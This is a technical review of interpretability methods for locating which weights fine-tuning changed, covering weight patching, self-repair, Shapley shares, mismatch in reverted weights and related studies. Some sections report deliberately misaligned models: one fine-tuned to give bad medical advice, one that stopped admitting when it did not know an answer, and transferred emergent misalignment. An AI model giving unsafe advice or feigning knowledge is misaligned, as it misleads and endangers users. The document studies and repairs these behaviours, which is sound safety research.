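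Ranking neurons by their gate or up weights alone reproduced much of the full ranking, whereas ranking them by their down weights alone did much worse. Restoring neurons also worked best when the researchers chose them by the gate and up weights together. The relevant changes therefore seem to have more effect on when a neuron fires than on what it writes. Lee and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2, where preference training left the toxic neurons' output vectors almost unchanged.

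The shallow neurons also act as a group. No single neuron accounted for the behaviour, and ablating more and more of them did little at first, then caused a sudden collapse. Neurons in layers after the yardstick had more additive effects. Restoring them in the base model recovered a large share of the behaviour, so it is not written only in the shallow layers.

Most of the important components were specific to a task. Restoring the top 2,000 early neurons for one instruction usually improved the base model most on that instruction and less on the other five. Restoring the top 5% of heads and neurons brought back a substantial part of instruction following in all three models, and components chosen by weight patching did better than those chosen by activation patching. However, 5% of the components in these models still includes thousands of neurons.

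The scores also proved useful for combining models. Sun and colleagues merged a coding model with an instruction-following one, weighting each component towards the model that scored higher there. The merged model scored 53.97 on IFEval, compared with 40.30 for simple averaging. In three of the four combinations they tried, their merge had the best average over six benchmarks, and in the fourth it came slightly behind an existing method. They did not test a merge guided by activation-patching scores, which would have shown whether the advantage comes specifically from locating the sources of a behaviour.

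### Estimating the scores with gradients

To avoid transplanting every neuron in turn, Sun and colleagues estimate a component's score from the slope of the alignment measure at the base model's weights:

estimated score = sum over the component's weights of (delta × gradient) / [alignment(tuned) − alignment(base)]

Suppose fine-tuning raised one weight by 0.02, and alignment rises by 3 for each unit increase in that weight. The estimated gain is 0.02 × 3 = 0.06, or 15% of a gap of 0.4. A single backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find gradients, gives this slope for every weight.

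The estimate is fast, but its accuracy varies. The table shows how many of the top 20 heads or top 1,000 neurons the estimate and the exact method have in common, averaged over the six tasks. It also shows how long each method takes on three graphics cards.

| Components and model | Overlap with exact ranking | Exact method | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, 3B | 66% | 6 minutes | 4 seconds |
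| Heads, 8B | 67.5% | 18 minutes | 5 seconds |
| Heads, 13B | 66% | 52 minutes | 16 seconds |
| Neurons, 3B | 80% | 25 hours | 6 seconds |
| Neurons, 8B | 53% | 5.6 days | 5 seconds |
| Neurons, 13B | 49% | 20 days | 28 seconds |

The exact method is fast enough for heads that there is little reason to use the estimate. For neurons in the two larger models, about half of the estimated top 1,000 don't belong there. The estimate is likely to be wrong wherever the effect of a small weight change is a poor guide to the effect of the full change. For example, a neuron that is firmly switched off in the base model has a gradient near zero, so its estimated effect is almost zero even if its full delta switches it on. Running the exact test on the top candidates removes false positives but can't recover neurons that the estimate left out.

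### Swapping weights one token at a time

A model that has learned a new fact might attach it to a name as soon as it reads the name, or look it up just before answering. Nief and colleagues tested these possibilities with dynamic weight grafting, which swaps weights token by token. They invented 1,000 films, each with two real actors, and taught four small models about them (Gemma 1.1 2B, Llama 3.2 1B, Pythia 2.8B and GPT-2 XL). A test prompt gave one actor, as in "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with", and the model had to name the other.

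Using tuned weights only on the first actor's name tests what the paper calls enrichment, in which the name's representation already contains the new fact and the base weights at the end of the prompt extract the co-star from it. Using tuned weights only on the last token tests recall, in which the tuned weights retrieve the fact from a name that the base model processed. In terms of f, the last token computes f(base, tuned input) under enrichment and f(tuned, base input) under recall.

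With tuned weights at both places, all four models performed nearly as well as after full fine-tuning. Either place alone was sometimes enough, depending on the model and the prompt's wording. Gemma and Llama had much stronger recall than the two older models, while GPT-2 XL seemed to have the strongest enrichment.

Nief and colleagues also tested the reverse, using tuned weights at every token except the name and the last one. Accuracy fell to nearly zero, about the same as in the base model, so the model needs tuned weights in at least one of those two places. GPT-2 XL was again different. It still did fairly well with base weights at the last token and tuned weights everywhere else, so it may extract the co-star at a token between the name and the last one and pass the answer on.

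The accuracy measure is generous because it counts an answer as correct if the right name is among the model's five most likely next tokens. Nief and colleagues print the probabilities for five randomly chosen prompts on which Gemma used tuned weights only for the last token. The right name was in the top five for four of the prompts but was the most likely token for only one. The researchers chose this measure because grafted models often favour common words or names. Stricter and looser cut-offs gave the same general pattern, though each route on its own looked weaker with the stricter ones.

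The routes also depend on the training. When the researchers lowered the learning rate and mixed in ordinary text, the two routes still worked together, but each worked less well alone. The same happened when they trained Gemma on 20 Wikipedia articles about real films, with five rewritten versions of each.

### Which weights look up the fact

A language model trained only on "Tom Cruise starred with Josh Hartnett" generally fails to learn that Josh Hartnett starred with Tom Cruise. Nief and colleagues used this known weakness to find the parts responsible for recall. They trained a "task model" on the right kind of sentence but not on the facts in the direction they were testing, and a "relation model" on the facts in both directions.

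They then copied weights from the relation model into the task model at the last token. In Gemma and Llama, copying the attention output matrices and the MLPs worked almost as well as copying all the attention and MLP weights. Most of the effect came from the last quarter of the layers. Copying the MLPs without the output matrices worked noticeably worse. This surprised the researchers because earlier work had associated stored facts mainly with MLPs.

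Query, key and value weights seem unimportant in this comparison only because the task model had already learned suitable ones. When the researchers instead started from the original pretrained model and added the relation model's output matrices and MLPs at the last token, recall also needed attention weights from the task model, both at the last token and at the actor's name. The weights that appeared responsible for recalling the same fact therefore depended on which model the researchers started from.

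### Early weights, later tokens

The effects of weights in one part of a network can appear at a different depth and a different token. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked language models whether German texts were written by people or by AI. A score called d′ measured how well their answers separated the two groups. It is zero at chance and negative when the models judge human texts to be more AI-like than AI texts. On textbook summaries, supervised fine-tuning lowered d′ from −0.12 to −0.50 in OLMo 2 7B and from 0.43 to −0.04 in Apertus 1.5 8B.

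He combined the lower layers of one version of each model with the upper layers of the other, and found that the weights responsible for the change were in the early layers. Then he exchanged residual-stream states between the versions at chosen tokens. From about halfway up the network, exchanging the states on the summary no longer transferred the change, but exchanging those on the question that followed did. A researcher who only patched activations in the middle of the network would find the effect at the question and could easily miss that weights in much earlier layers had produced it.

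Laubrock also tested whether the same models could judge negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Supervised fine-tuning improved these answers, and this time the weights responsible were in the middle layers. One training stage can change two judgements through different parts of a network. He warns that a mixed model can score outside the range of the two models it came from, and that some of the effect then comes from the mixing itself.

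A related experiment swaps the keys and values that a model stores for earlier tokens. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) reports that this can transfer habits like answering in lowercase or in German, and some emergent misalignment, mostly through a few tokens in the system prompt and the chat template (the markers between turns). These tokens were identical in every training example, so fine-tuning may have stored the behaviour there. New capabilities mostly did not transfer. But the keys and values stored at a token depend on all the layers below, so these results show where the information travels but not which weights put it there.

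### What "source" can mean

Transplanting weights is better evidence of a source than pasting activations, because it leaves out changes that a component inherits. Even so, Sun and colleagues call the components they find "candidate" sources and say the result depends on the models compared, the size of the units and how they applied the measure.

The choice of models strongly affects the result. In the film experiments, the attention weights seemed necessary when Nief and colleagues started from the pretrained model and nearly irrelevant when they started from the task model. In OLMo 2, d′ on the textbook summaries moved only from −0.50 after supervised fine-tuning to −0.44 at the end of training, so someone who took the supervised model as the base would find almost no change to locate.

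This method can trace a behaviour only to weights included in the units being swapped. Sun and colleagues swap only a head's query and output weights, so their ranking leaves out changes to the key and value weights. If fine-tuning wrote part of an instruction-following skill there, the method would miss it, which may exaggerate the contrast between neurons that store the skill and heads that route it. Testing units one at a time also misses changes that work only in combination, and the sudden collapse among the shallow neurons suggests that such changes are common.

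The alignment score can identify sources in only part of the network. A component after layer 17 of the 3B model can't affect the residual stream at layer 17, so its score is zero however much its weights contribute to the final answer. Sun and colleagues judge these later components separately, by how close they bring the base model's next-token probabilities to the tuned model's. The "shallow" sources are therefore sources of the instruction direction, and the method could establish this for only six IFEval tasks because the directions for the others were too weak to use.

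## Why a small effect need not mean a small role

Reverting a component may leave a new behaviour almost intact even though that component's weight changes alone could produce most of it. This happens when other changes in the tuned model can also produce the behaviour. Conversely, reverting either of two sets of changes can greatly weaken the behaviour, even though keeping only one of them produces almost none of it.

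### Four models instead of two

Suppose fine-tuning raised a model's score from 20 to 80, and a researcher divides the weight changes into two parts, A and B. Keeping or reverting each part gives four models to test. The scores below are invented to show two extremes.

| Model | Redundant case | Joint case |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20 | 20 |
| Only A's changes | 70 | 22 |
| Only B's changes | 75 | 21 |
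| Both (fully tuned) | 80 | 80 |

In the redundant case, reverting A while B's changes stay in place lowers the score by only 5 points, to 75. Yet A's changes alone raise the score from 20 to 70, which is 83% of the gain. In the joint case, reverting A lowers the score by 59 points and reverting B lowers it by 58. These drops add up to 117 points, although the whole gain is only 60, and neither part's changes alone produce even 4% of that gain.

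An interaction term measures how far the two parts depart from simply adding up:

interaction = score(both) − score(A only) − score(B only) + score(base)

The interaction is −45 in the redundant case and +57 in the joint case. This is the same calculation as the joint effect of early and late layers, applied to a test score. The drop in score from removing a part equals the gain the part brings on its own plus the interaction. For A, that is 50 − 45 = 5 in the redundant case and 2 + 57 = 59 in the joint case. A drop near zero can therefore mean that a part does nothing, or that it brings a large gain on its own and a negative interaction cancels it out.

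In activation patching, too, the usual estimate of a component's effect includes its interactions with other components, as *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows. In tests on GPT-2, the estimate either missed components whose importance depended on the state of others or overstated their importance.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, gives each part a single share of the gain. The researcher adds the parts to the base model in every possible order, records how much the score rises when each part joins, and averages the results for that part. In the redundant case, A adds 50 points if it joins first and 5 if it joins second, so its share is 27.5, and B's is 32.5. In the joint case, the shares are 30.5 for A and 29.5 for B.

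Shapley shares always add up to the whole gain, while removal losses and recoveries may not. But each share is an average, which hides the difference between the joint and redundant cases. In both, the two parts get nearly equal shares, as they would if each added 30 points regardless of the other, even though reverting A would eliminate the behaviour only in the joint case.

Each extra part also doubles the number of mixed models. Three groups of weights give 8 models, ten give 1,024, and the 32 layers of a typical language model give more than four billion. Reverting every pair of those layers takes only 496 tests, but it would miss a behaviour that any one of three layers could sustain on its own. Researchers can instead estimate Shapley shares from a sample of orders, or test a few large groups.

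### Overlapping changes in five image classifiers

Liao and colleagues' chart classifier is close to the redundant case. It lost no accuracy when they reverted its attention value and output matrices, and in two further training runs accuracy rose very slightly after the same reversion.

They repeated the experiment on three standard sets of photographs showing flowers, land seen from satellites, and aircraft. They also ran the flower task on a smaller version of CLIP. In every setting they trained only the last six blocks of the image network and kept the text side fixed. The table gives accuracy in per cent and the accuracy lost through removal in percentage points.

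| Setting | Base | Tuned | Value-output cost | Value-output recovery | MLP cost | MLP recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charts | 13.6 | 98.5 | 0.0 | 81% | 1.4 | 99% |
| Flowers | 78.7 | 99.0 | 1.5 | 55% | 5.0 | 86% |
| Satellite images | 47.0 | 97.7 | 1.0 | 87% | 2.4 | 96% |
| Aircraft | 31.1 | 74.3 | 6.1 | 43% | 12.7 | 68% |
| Flowers, smaller model | 69.7 | 97.4 | 3.0 | 44% | 12.4 | 81% |

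The aircraft results differ most clearly from the chart results. Even the fully tuned model got a quarter of the aircraft wrong, and reverting either group of weights noticeably reduced accuracy. Even so, reverting the value and output matrices lost just 14% of the gain, while keeping only their changes regained 43%.

Reverting an important part of the model may barely change accuracy, partly because accuracy depends only on whether the right class comes first, not on how far ahead it is. Suppose the right class trails by 2 in the base model, and fine-tuning adds 3 to its score through part A and 4 through part B. Either part is enough to put it first, and with both it leads by 5. Reverting A cuts the lead to 2, but the answer stays the same. The effects of A and B on the score add up here, and they look redundant only when the lead is reduced to a right or wrong answer.

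The margins in the CLIP experiments suggest that this happened to a large extent. Reverting the value and output matrices lowered the margin in all five settings, not only on the charts. The recoveries of the value-output, query-key and MLP changes sum to between 1.3 and 2.2 for accuracy, but only 0.84 to 1.12 for the margin. So the three groups seem to make largely separate contributions to the margin, and on easy tasks one or two of those contributions are often enough for a correct answer.

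Cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right class, falls between the two measures. On charts and satellite images, reverting the value and output matrices had no clear effect on the loss, while keeping only their changes recovered 75% and 82% of the improvement. In the other three settings, reverting them clearly raised the loss, most for aircraft. Loss can also hide a contribution, because it flattens out as the probability of the right class approaches one.

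### Random subsets and shared corrections

If the overlap were complete, any equally large set of changes might do as well. Liao and colleagues therefore ran ten matched random controls in each setting, each of which kept the changes made to a sixth of the attention and MLP weights in the tuned blocks. Unlike DARE, these controls did not rescale the changes they kept.

In every setting, the value and output weights recovered more of the loss improvement than any of the ten random subsets. They recovered 48–82%, while the random subsets recovered 26–61% on average. On aircraft, the value and output weights alone reached an accuracy of 49.3%, and the best random subset reached 40.4%. So the choice of weights matters, but useful changes are spread widely through the tuned blocks. The random subsets contained the same number of weights, but the comparison didn't control for how much fine-tuning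 had changed them, so part of the advantage could come from larger changes.

Two groups of changes could both recover much of the gain by correcting errors on different images. To check, the researchers looked only at images that the base model had got wrong. On the charts, the model with only the value-output changes and the model with only the MLP changes both corrected the same 532 of 674 errors, or 79%. On aircraft, they both corrected the same 345 of 1,379, or 25%. They also gave the same wrong answer to another 448 aircraft, so counting how often the two models agree would exaggerate the overlap in what they had learned.

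Some of this overlap would occur by chance. If the two models' corrections on the charts had been unrelated, the overlap would have been only 1.8 percentage points lower, because each model corrected most of the errors. On aircraft, the overlap was 11.4 points above chance, although some of that excess may come from images that are easier for any model.

A finer test shows how much an effect depends on what else is in the network. Liao and colleagues found directions in the attention heads' output that matched descriptions of chart patterns, such as "double top". Removing 56 of these directions from the fully tuned model lowered accuracy by 2.9 points. Removing such directions from the model that kept only the value-output changes lowered it by roughly 31 points, or about 37% of the full fine-tuning gain. The procedures differed slightly, and both also removed the base weights' output in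 those directions, so neither undid only the fine-tuning changes. Still, someone who had seen only the first result would have greatly underestimated the role of these directions.

The researchers originally expected that changes with a small effect when reverted would also recover little of the gain. They predicted that reverting the value and output changes would lose at most five points, that these changes would recover at most 25% of the gain, and that the MLP changes would recover at least half. This hypothesis failed because the value and output changes always recovered at least 43%. They designed the loss, margin and random-subset tests after seeing the accuracy results, so these tests are follow-up analyses, not independent predictions. All five settings share one training recipe, and other recipes or larger sets of trainable weights might produce less overlap.

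### Redundancy in the weights and compensation within a run

A behaviour can survive a reversion because training also changed another component enough to produce the behaviour on its own. That component works the same way after the reversion as it did before. For example, the language models that Nief and colleagues studied could sometimes recall a new fact through tuned weights at either of two places in a prompt.

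The new behaviour can also survive because a later component changes its output when its input changes, which is called self-repair. Self-repair doesn't change any weights, and the later component would return to its usual output if the researcher restored the reverted component's fine-tuned weights.

When reverting a component has little effect, a later component may already have been contributing enough to sustain the behaviour, or its output may have changed to compensate. To tell which, the researcher records the later component's output in the tuned model, then holds it at that value while reverting the earlier component. If the behaviour survives, the later component was already contributing enough. If it disappears, the behaviour depended on the change in the later component's output.

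Liao and colleagues did not run this test, so the small drops in performance they found when removing changes could reflect either explanation or both. The recoveries don't settle the question, because they show that the MLP changes can classify charts when attention keeps its base weights, but not whether the MLP blocks already wrote as much in the fully tuned model.

### How self-repair works

Researchers first found self-repair in GPT-2 small, on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", and three attention heads known as name movers copy it to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives recent measurements. In the intact model, the right name led the wrong one by 2.57 logits. Ablating all three name movers reduced the lead by only 0.28, because eight backup heads roughly tripled their contribution,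 from 0.57 to 1.68. Freezing the backup heads at their original outputs reduced the lead by a further 0.57.

*Copy Suppression* (2023) describes two other heads in GPT-2 small that lower the score of the name the model is about to predict. When the name movers are removed, these heads have less to suppress, so the answer's score falls less than it otherwise would. They accounted for 39% of the self-repair in this task.

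In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found both kinds of response in a seven-billion-parameter language model. They ablated one attention layer at a time while the model completed 1,209 factual statements. A later attention layer often contributed more, and late MLP layers that normally lower the leading answer's score lowered it less. At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

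Nobody has established why training produces this. An early suggestion was dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and so favours networks that can work without them. McGrath and colleagues ruled it out as a necessary cause, because their model was trained without it. They speculate that ordinary weight updates sometimes break a component, which would have a similar effect.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the tests to single heads and ordinary text. They compared the change in the right token's score with the change in what the ablated head wrote directly towards that token:

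self-repair = change in score − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head contributed 0.5 and the score fell by only 0.2 without it, self-repair was −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair appeared in several families of models, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely between tokens. Sometimes the score even rose after the ablation.

About 30% of the average head's direct contribution came back through normalisation alone. Ablating a head usually makes the residual stream shorter, and the final Norm step then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that remains. If S is the original divisor and S′ the new one,

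change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct contribution

Suppose the original score is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Ablating the head then changes the score by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31, so a 2% rescaling makes the measured effect nearly two fifths smaller than the head's contribution. Reverting a component normally changes its output much less than ablating it does, so the rescaling should matter less in a reversion experiment.

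### Whether a reversion sets it off

The classic experiments remove a component's normal output entirely, while a reverted component keeps working with its base weights. If backups switch on only when a component fails completely, reversion would rarely trigger them. If they respond in proportion to the missing signal, reversion would trigger a small response every time.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, present evidence for a proportional response. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried slightly more than half of the verdict. They then varied the strength of the signal in these core neurons, from 1 (normal) through 0 (no information) to −1 (the signal for the opposite answer), and measured how much each of 81 later components contributed to the right verdict:

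contribution = own + γ × strength

Here "own" is the component's contribution when the core signal is zero, and γ is its fixed response to that signal. Suppose own is 1 and γ is −3. The component normally contributes 1 − 3 = −2, which opposes the verdict. Without the core signal, it contributes +1. This increase comes entirely from removing its negative response to the signal, although it can look like compensation for the signal's loss.

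Of the 81 components, 68 had a γ clearly different from zero, and it was negative for 52 of them. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the contributions at two intermediate strengths fairly well (R² of 0.65 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect). The researchers conclude that self-repair releases an opposition already present in the intact model. Their evidence comes mainly from one task, and they selected components that promote or suppress words related to truth, so other components may behave differently.

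The backup heads in GPT-2 fit this account in some respects. They already contributed 0.57 before the ablation, and Gong and colleagues found that the heads' response grew as more name movers were removed. Ahmad and colleagues tested ten heads on the same task. Seven followed the straight-line rule, all with a negative γ.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) made the closest measurement to a reversion in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, where they rounded the weights of selected attention heads to four bits. The heads kept working, but less accurately. In a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, coarse rounding of ten heads removed 1.70 logits of their direct contribution to the right name, but the model's final lead for that name fell by only 0.54. Small weight changes can therefore trigger substantial compensation, at least on the name task.

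Larger models compensated less. With better rounding, 55% of the lost contribution reached the output in the smallest Pythia model, compared with 91% in the 12-billion-parameter one. The table gives the results, in logits, of a freezing test the researchers ran after ablating heads in both models.

| | Pythia 410M | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution lost | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Fall in the final lead | −0.07 | 0.58 |
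| Fall with backup heads frozen | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| Fall with backup and suppressing heads frozen | 0.73 | 1.02 |

The smaller model's lead rose slightly after the ablation. Most of the repair came from its suppression heads, which had less to suppress. The 12-billion-parameter model has little suppression that could be reduced in this way. Its backup heads still helped, because freezing them made the damage worse, but they made up for much less of it.

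On this task, the effect of removing a head understates its direct contribution far more in the small model than in the large one. Gupta and colleagues studied only name retrieval in models without task-specific fine-tuning, so the size of this understatement in a reversion experiment remains to be measured. But their results show that an experimenter can't take a correction for self-repair from a small model and apply it to a larger one.

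### Looking for the backups

A component that does nothing until another fails is hard to find. Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single components in an intact model can be identical for such a backup and for a component that has no role. The remedy is to disable the main components, then measure the others again.

Their method ablates each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after the main components have been removed, and ranks candidates by how much their effect grows. The method also works for reversion. In the redundant case at the start of this section, reverting B lowers the score by 10 points in the tuned model but by 55 once A has been reverted. The increase of 45 is the interaction between A and B with its sign reversed. When the researcher has removed several components, the change in a candidate's effect combines its interactions with each of them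 and with every group of them. The method takes about two test runs per candidate and avoids testing every combination.

In GPT-2 small, this ranking placed a known backup head above another head 94% of the time. The best method that used only the intact model reached 67%, and chance is 50%. Disabling other sets of three heads, which damaged the model about as much, gave only 40%, so the method was not just picking out heads that matter in any damaged model. The evidence from other tasks is weaker. Across 12 tests, the ranking had an average correlation of only 0.12 with how much repair each head did.

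Another approach is to repeat the search. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that make ten vision-language models refuse harmful requests. They set each candidate neuron to its average activation on safe requests and checked whether refusal became less likely. They then kept all the confirmed neurons at those values and searched again, for three rounds in total.

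The first round found only 38–78% of each model's eventual total. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the three rounds found 76, 22 and 7 neurons. The count did not always fall from one round to the next. One model yielded 50, 55 and 25, and another 64, 29 and 30, so three rounds may not have been enough to find every neuron involved.

The neurons found in later rounds may not be backups, because earlier rounds may not have tested them. Each round tested at most 500 of roughly 2,000 candidates, ranked them afresh and left out the neurons that earlier rounds had confirmed. Repeating the second search with the first round's neurons restored would show which of the new ones matter only when the first round's neurons are disabled.

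## Why a large effect need not mean the part carries the behaviour

Reverting ten attention heads may appear to stop a fine-tuned model from giving harmful advice even if those heads don't carry the behaviour. The old and new weights may work badly together, the edit may have weakened everything the model does, or the test score may have changed while the model's written answers stayed much the same.

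### Old and new weights that don't fit together

Fine-tuning adjusts weights jointly, so the right value for one weight depends on the values of others. Reverting only some of them creates a combination that never occurred in training. For example, a network might multiply its input by one weight and then by another, with both weights equal to 1 in the base model and −1 after fine-tuning. The minus signs cancel, so the two models give identical outputs. Reverting either weight alone still has a large effect, flipping the sign of every output, even though fine-tuning added no new behaviour.

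A mixed model that does worse than both of the models it came from is a warning sign, as Laubrock noted. Losing a new skill should at worst return a model to its base level, so a lower score means that the reversion also broke something older. This may have happened when Ward and colleagues removed the MLP adapters from their reasoning model and it fell below its base on competition mathematics. Mismatch may also explain some of the collapse that Ye and colleagues saw after restoring the earliest layers. This warning sign is missing when the new behaviour is unwanted, such as giving harmful advice. The base model hardly ever gives such advice, and neither does a model that can no longer write sensibly, so damage from mismatch can be mistaken for removal of the behaviour.

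A larger edit can also do less harm than a smaller one. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on a name-completion task, replacing attention heads' outputs with those from a prompt containing other names. Replacing all 144 heads' outputs cut the right name's lead by 3.68 logits, while replacing only those of the 26 heads in the known circuit for the task cut it by about 4.7.

They also prove a limit on the interaction that causes such results:

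size of interaction ≤ change in the part × change in everything that bypasses it × curvature of the score

Curvature measures how much the effect of one change depends on the others, and it is zero when the effects add up. The proof is about pasted activations, but if reversion works similarly, the mismatch should be slight after light fine-tuning and worse after long training that changes the whole network.

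### Restoring honesty neurons

Shi and colleagues repaired a question-answering model that had stopped admitting when it didn't know an answer, using a method that includes a step meant to correct mismatch. They began with evidence that fine-tuning had not destroyed the model's knowledge of its own limits. When they trained the damaged model to say "I don't know", it recovered much of its honesty within 60 weight updates, which seems too few to learn the skill from scratch.

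They also trained probes on the model's internal states to tell answerable from unanswerable questions. The probes worked well at every layer of the tuned model, and probes trained on the base model still worked on the tuned one. Full fine-tuning gave the same result as low-rank adapters. But a probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it to judge what it knows. The test questions contained false premises, and a probe might be detecting only their odd content.

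To choose which neurons to restore, Shi and colleagues estimated each neuron's importance from its average squared gradient, a form of Fisher information. They did this once with 128 honesty examples and once with 128 examples of the fine-tuning task, then combined the two numbers:

priority = honesty importance × log(honesty importance / task importance)

A neuron with an importance of 4 for honesty and 1 for the task gets a priority of about 5.5. If its task importance were 8, the priority would be −2.8. They kept the top half of the neurons in each layer, then only the 40% of layers where those neurons had moved furthest relative to their original size. The final set covers about 20% of the model's parameters. (A "neuron" here is one slice of a weight matrix, not a whole MLP unit with its three strips.)

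This score is a proxy for how much harm fine-tuning did through a neuron. It estimates how sensitive the model's honesty is to changes in that neuron, and its derivation treats fine-tuning as random noise of equal strength in every weight. Real fine-tuning pushes weights in consistent directions. Shi and colleagues never reverted the neurons one by one, so their results apply to a fifth of the parameters as a block.

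After restoring the chosen neurons, the researchers adjusted those neurons' weights to compensate for the weights that stayed tuned. Suppose a layer computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, both weights are 1 in the base model, and fine-tuning changes them to 1.2 and 1.3. On an honesty question where both inputs are 1, the base output is 2. Restoring only w₁ gives 2.3, and lowering w₁ to 0.7 brings the output back to 2. The method calculates such adjustments for whole layers from how the inputs vary together on the honesty examples. The resulting weights differ from those of both the base and the tuned model, so this step goes beyond reversion.

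The researchers tested the repaired model on five sets of questions. They report F1 and a refusal gap, which is the refusal rate on unanswerable questions minus the rate on answerable ones. The gap matters because a model can get a decent F1 score by refusing nearly everything. For instance, when they mixed "I don't know" examples into the original fine-tuning data, the model's F1 on questions about things that do not exist was 67.01, but its refusal gap was only 1.35 points.

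The table shows the averages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after fine-tuning on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions.

| Neurons restored | Compensation | F1 | Refusal gap | Accuracy on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 52.0 | 31.1 | 30.65 |
| Random | No | 54.2 | 23.0 | 29.70 |
| Random | Yes | 65.4 | 36.3 | 29.60 |
| Chosen | No | 66.0 | 33.1 | 30.37 |
| Chosen | Yes | 72.8 | 42.6 | 30.30 |

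Reverting the chosen neurons without compensation produced two thirds of the full method's F1 gain but only about a sixth of its gain in the refusal gap. Reverting random neurons in the same way reduced the gap by eight points, as one would expect from mismatch. With compensation, reverting random neurons worked about as well as reverting the chosen ones without it. The same was true in a model fine-tuned on medical exam questions, where F1 was 67.4 for random neurons with compensation and 65.7 for chosen neurons without it.

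The full repair works well. It took under four minutes, compared with nearly nine for the fastest retraining method, and kept more of the task accuracy than the retraining methods did. But a good part of the benefit comes from the compensation, which pushes each layer's output on honesty questions towards the base model's. The uncompensated rows show the effect of reverting the neurons alone.

In those rows the chosen neurons beat the random ones by nearly 12 points of F1, so the selection picks out something useful. The random sets had the same number of neurons, but the chosen ones came from the layers that fine-tuning had changed most. Reverting them probably undid more of the fine-tuning delta, which could explain some of their advantage.

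Mismatch does not always do so much damage. In *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2024) repaired the safety of Llama-2-7b-chat after fine-tuning on mathematics. They first subtracted an unsafe model's weights from the safe model's to find which direction of change made the model safer. They then reverted entries of the fine-tuning delta that pointed the opposite way and were for weights important for refusing harmful requests. Finally, they recalibrated the entries that stayed tuned, to protect the model's mathematical ability. The share of harmless responses rose from 80.1% to 99.6%, while mathematics accuracy fell only from 43.06 to 42.91. Leaving out the recalibration did relatively little damage.

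Another remedy is to return some of the reverted weights to their tuned values. In *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used gradients to choose which weights to revert, then undid some of those reversions to limit the loss of task performance. Across 125 fine-tuned models, the rate of harmful answers fell from 33.25% to 1.74%, and task performance fell by 2.93%.

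### The right answer by an unnatural route

A mixed model can also produce the expected behaviour through a mechanism that neither original model uses. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that common interventions create internal states outside a model's normal range. These states are sometimes harmless, but they can activate pathways that normal inputs do not.

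Such pathways are hard to recognise in a real model, so Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted their own in four language models. The added pathways did nothing on any of the ordinary test prompts. The researchers could then switch a planted pathway off to check whether a successful intervention depended on it.

Interventions were trained to make a model choose "he" instead of "she", or the reverse. When pathways planted in the model took individual neurons outside their normal range, 81–100% of the interventions' successes depended mainly on those pathways. In the original GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In one restricted search in Qwen2.5-7B, on a test of subject-verb agreement, the figure was about 30%.

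A large effect therefore seems most likely to mislead when a search has many options and keeps whatever gives the right answer. Liu and Chen's test holds later neurons within the ranges they have in normal runs that give the same answer, then checks whether the effect remains. The test is much less reliable when each neuron stays within its range and only the combination is unusual.

### General damage and general nudges

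An edit may change the target behaviour only because it changes the model's behaviour in general. Safe LoRA, one of the methods Wu and colleagues compared with their own, raised the share of harmless responses to 99.9%, slightly higher than theirs, but cut mathematics accuracy from 43.06 to 22.61. Someone who measured only safety would have preferred Safe LoRA and missed the loss in accuracy.

An exploratory experiment from August 2026 shows a less obvious version of the problem. It used a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that had been fine-tuned with a low-rank adapter to give bad medical advice. The researcher divided the network into 784 attention heads and 224 slices of MLP neurons, then selected the 200 units that the adapter had changed most. The researcher replaced these units' activations with the base model's, one unit at a time, and scored each unit by how far this moved the model towards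 the safe option on multiple-choice medical questions.

A search then combined the best units, adding one at a time and rejecting any that lowered the score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, by more than a fixed amount. It stopped at 17 attention heads, all in layers 12–19.

Another language model, which did not know which method had produced each answer, judged written answers to 36 medical questions that the search had not used:

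| Condition | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned model | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Base activations pasted into 17 heads | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Three safe example answers in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
| Instruction to be safe in the prompt | 10 | 3 | 23 |

Pasting into the selected heads nearly restored the base model's behaviour. On the multiple-choice questions, it moved the fine-tuned model 8.0 logits towards the safe option, compared with 1.5 for 17 random heads. But it also moved the model 4.3 logits towards the right answer on the science questions, compared with 0.2 for the random heads. So at least some of the medical improvement may come from a general push towards correct answers.

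Another possible explanation is that training on bad medical advice also made the model less confident on science questions, in which case the paste would be undoing a real effect of fine-tuning. Comparing the fine-tuned model's science margin with the base model's would help to decide. It would also help to have the judge rate answers from the model with random heads pasted in, which was not one of the judged conditions.

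The experiment is even weaker evidence of where fine-tuning changed the weights. According to the researcher, the adapter changed only the MLP blocks' output matrices. If so, the 17 heads have the same weights in both models, so reverting those weights would do nothing, and any difference in the heads' outputs comes from changes in earlier layers.

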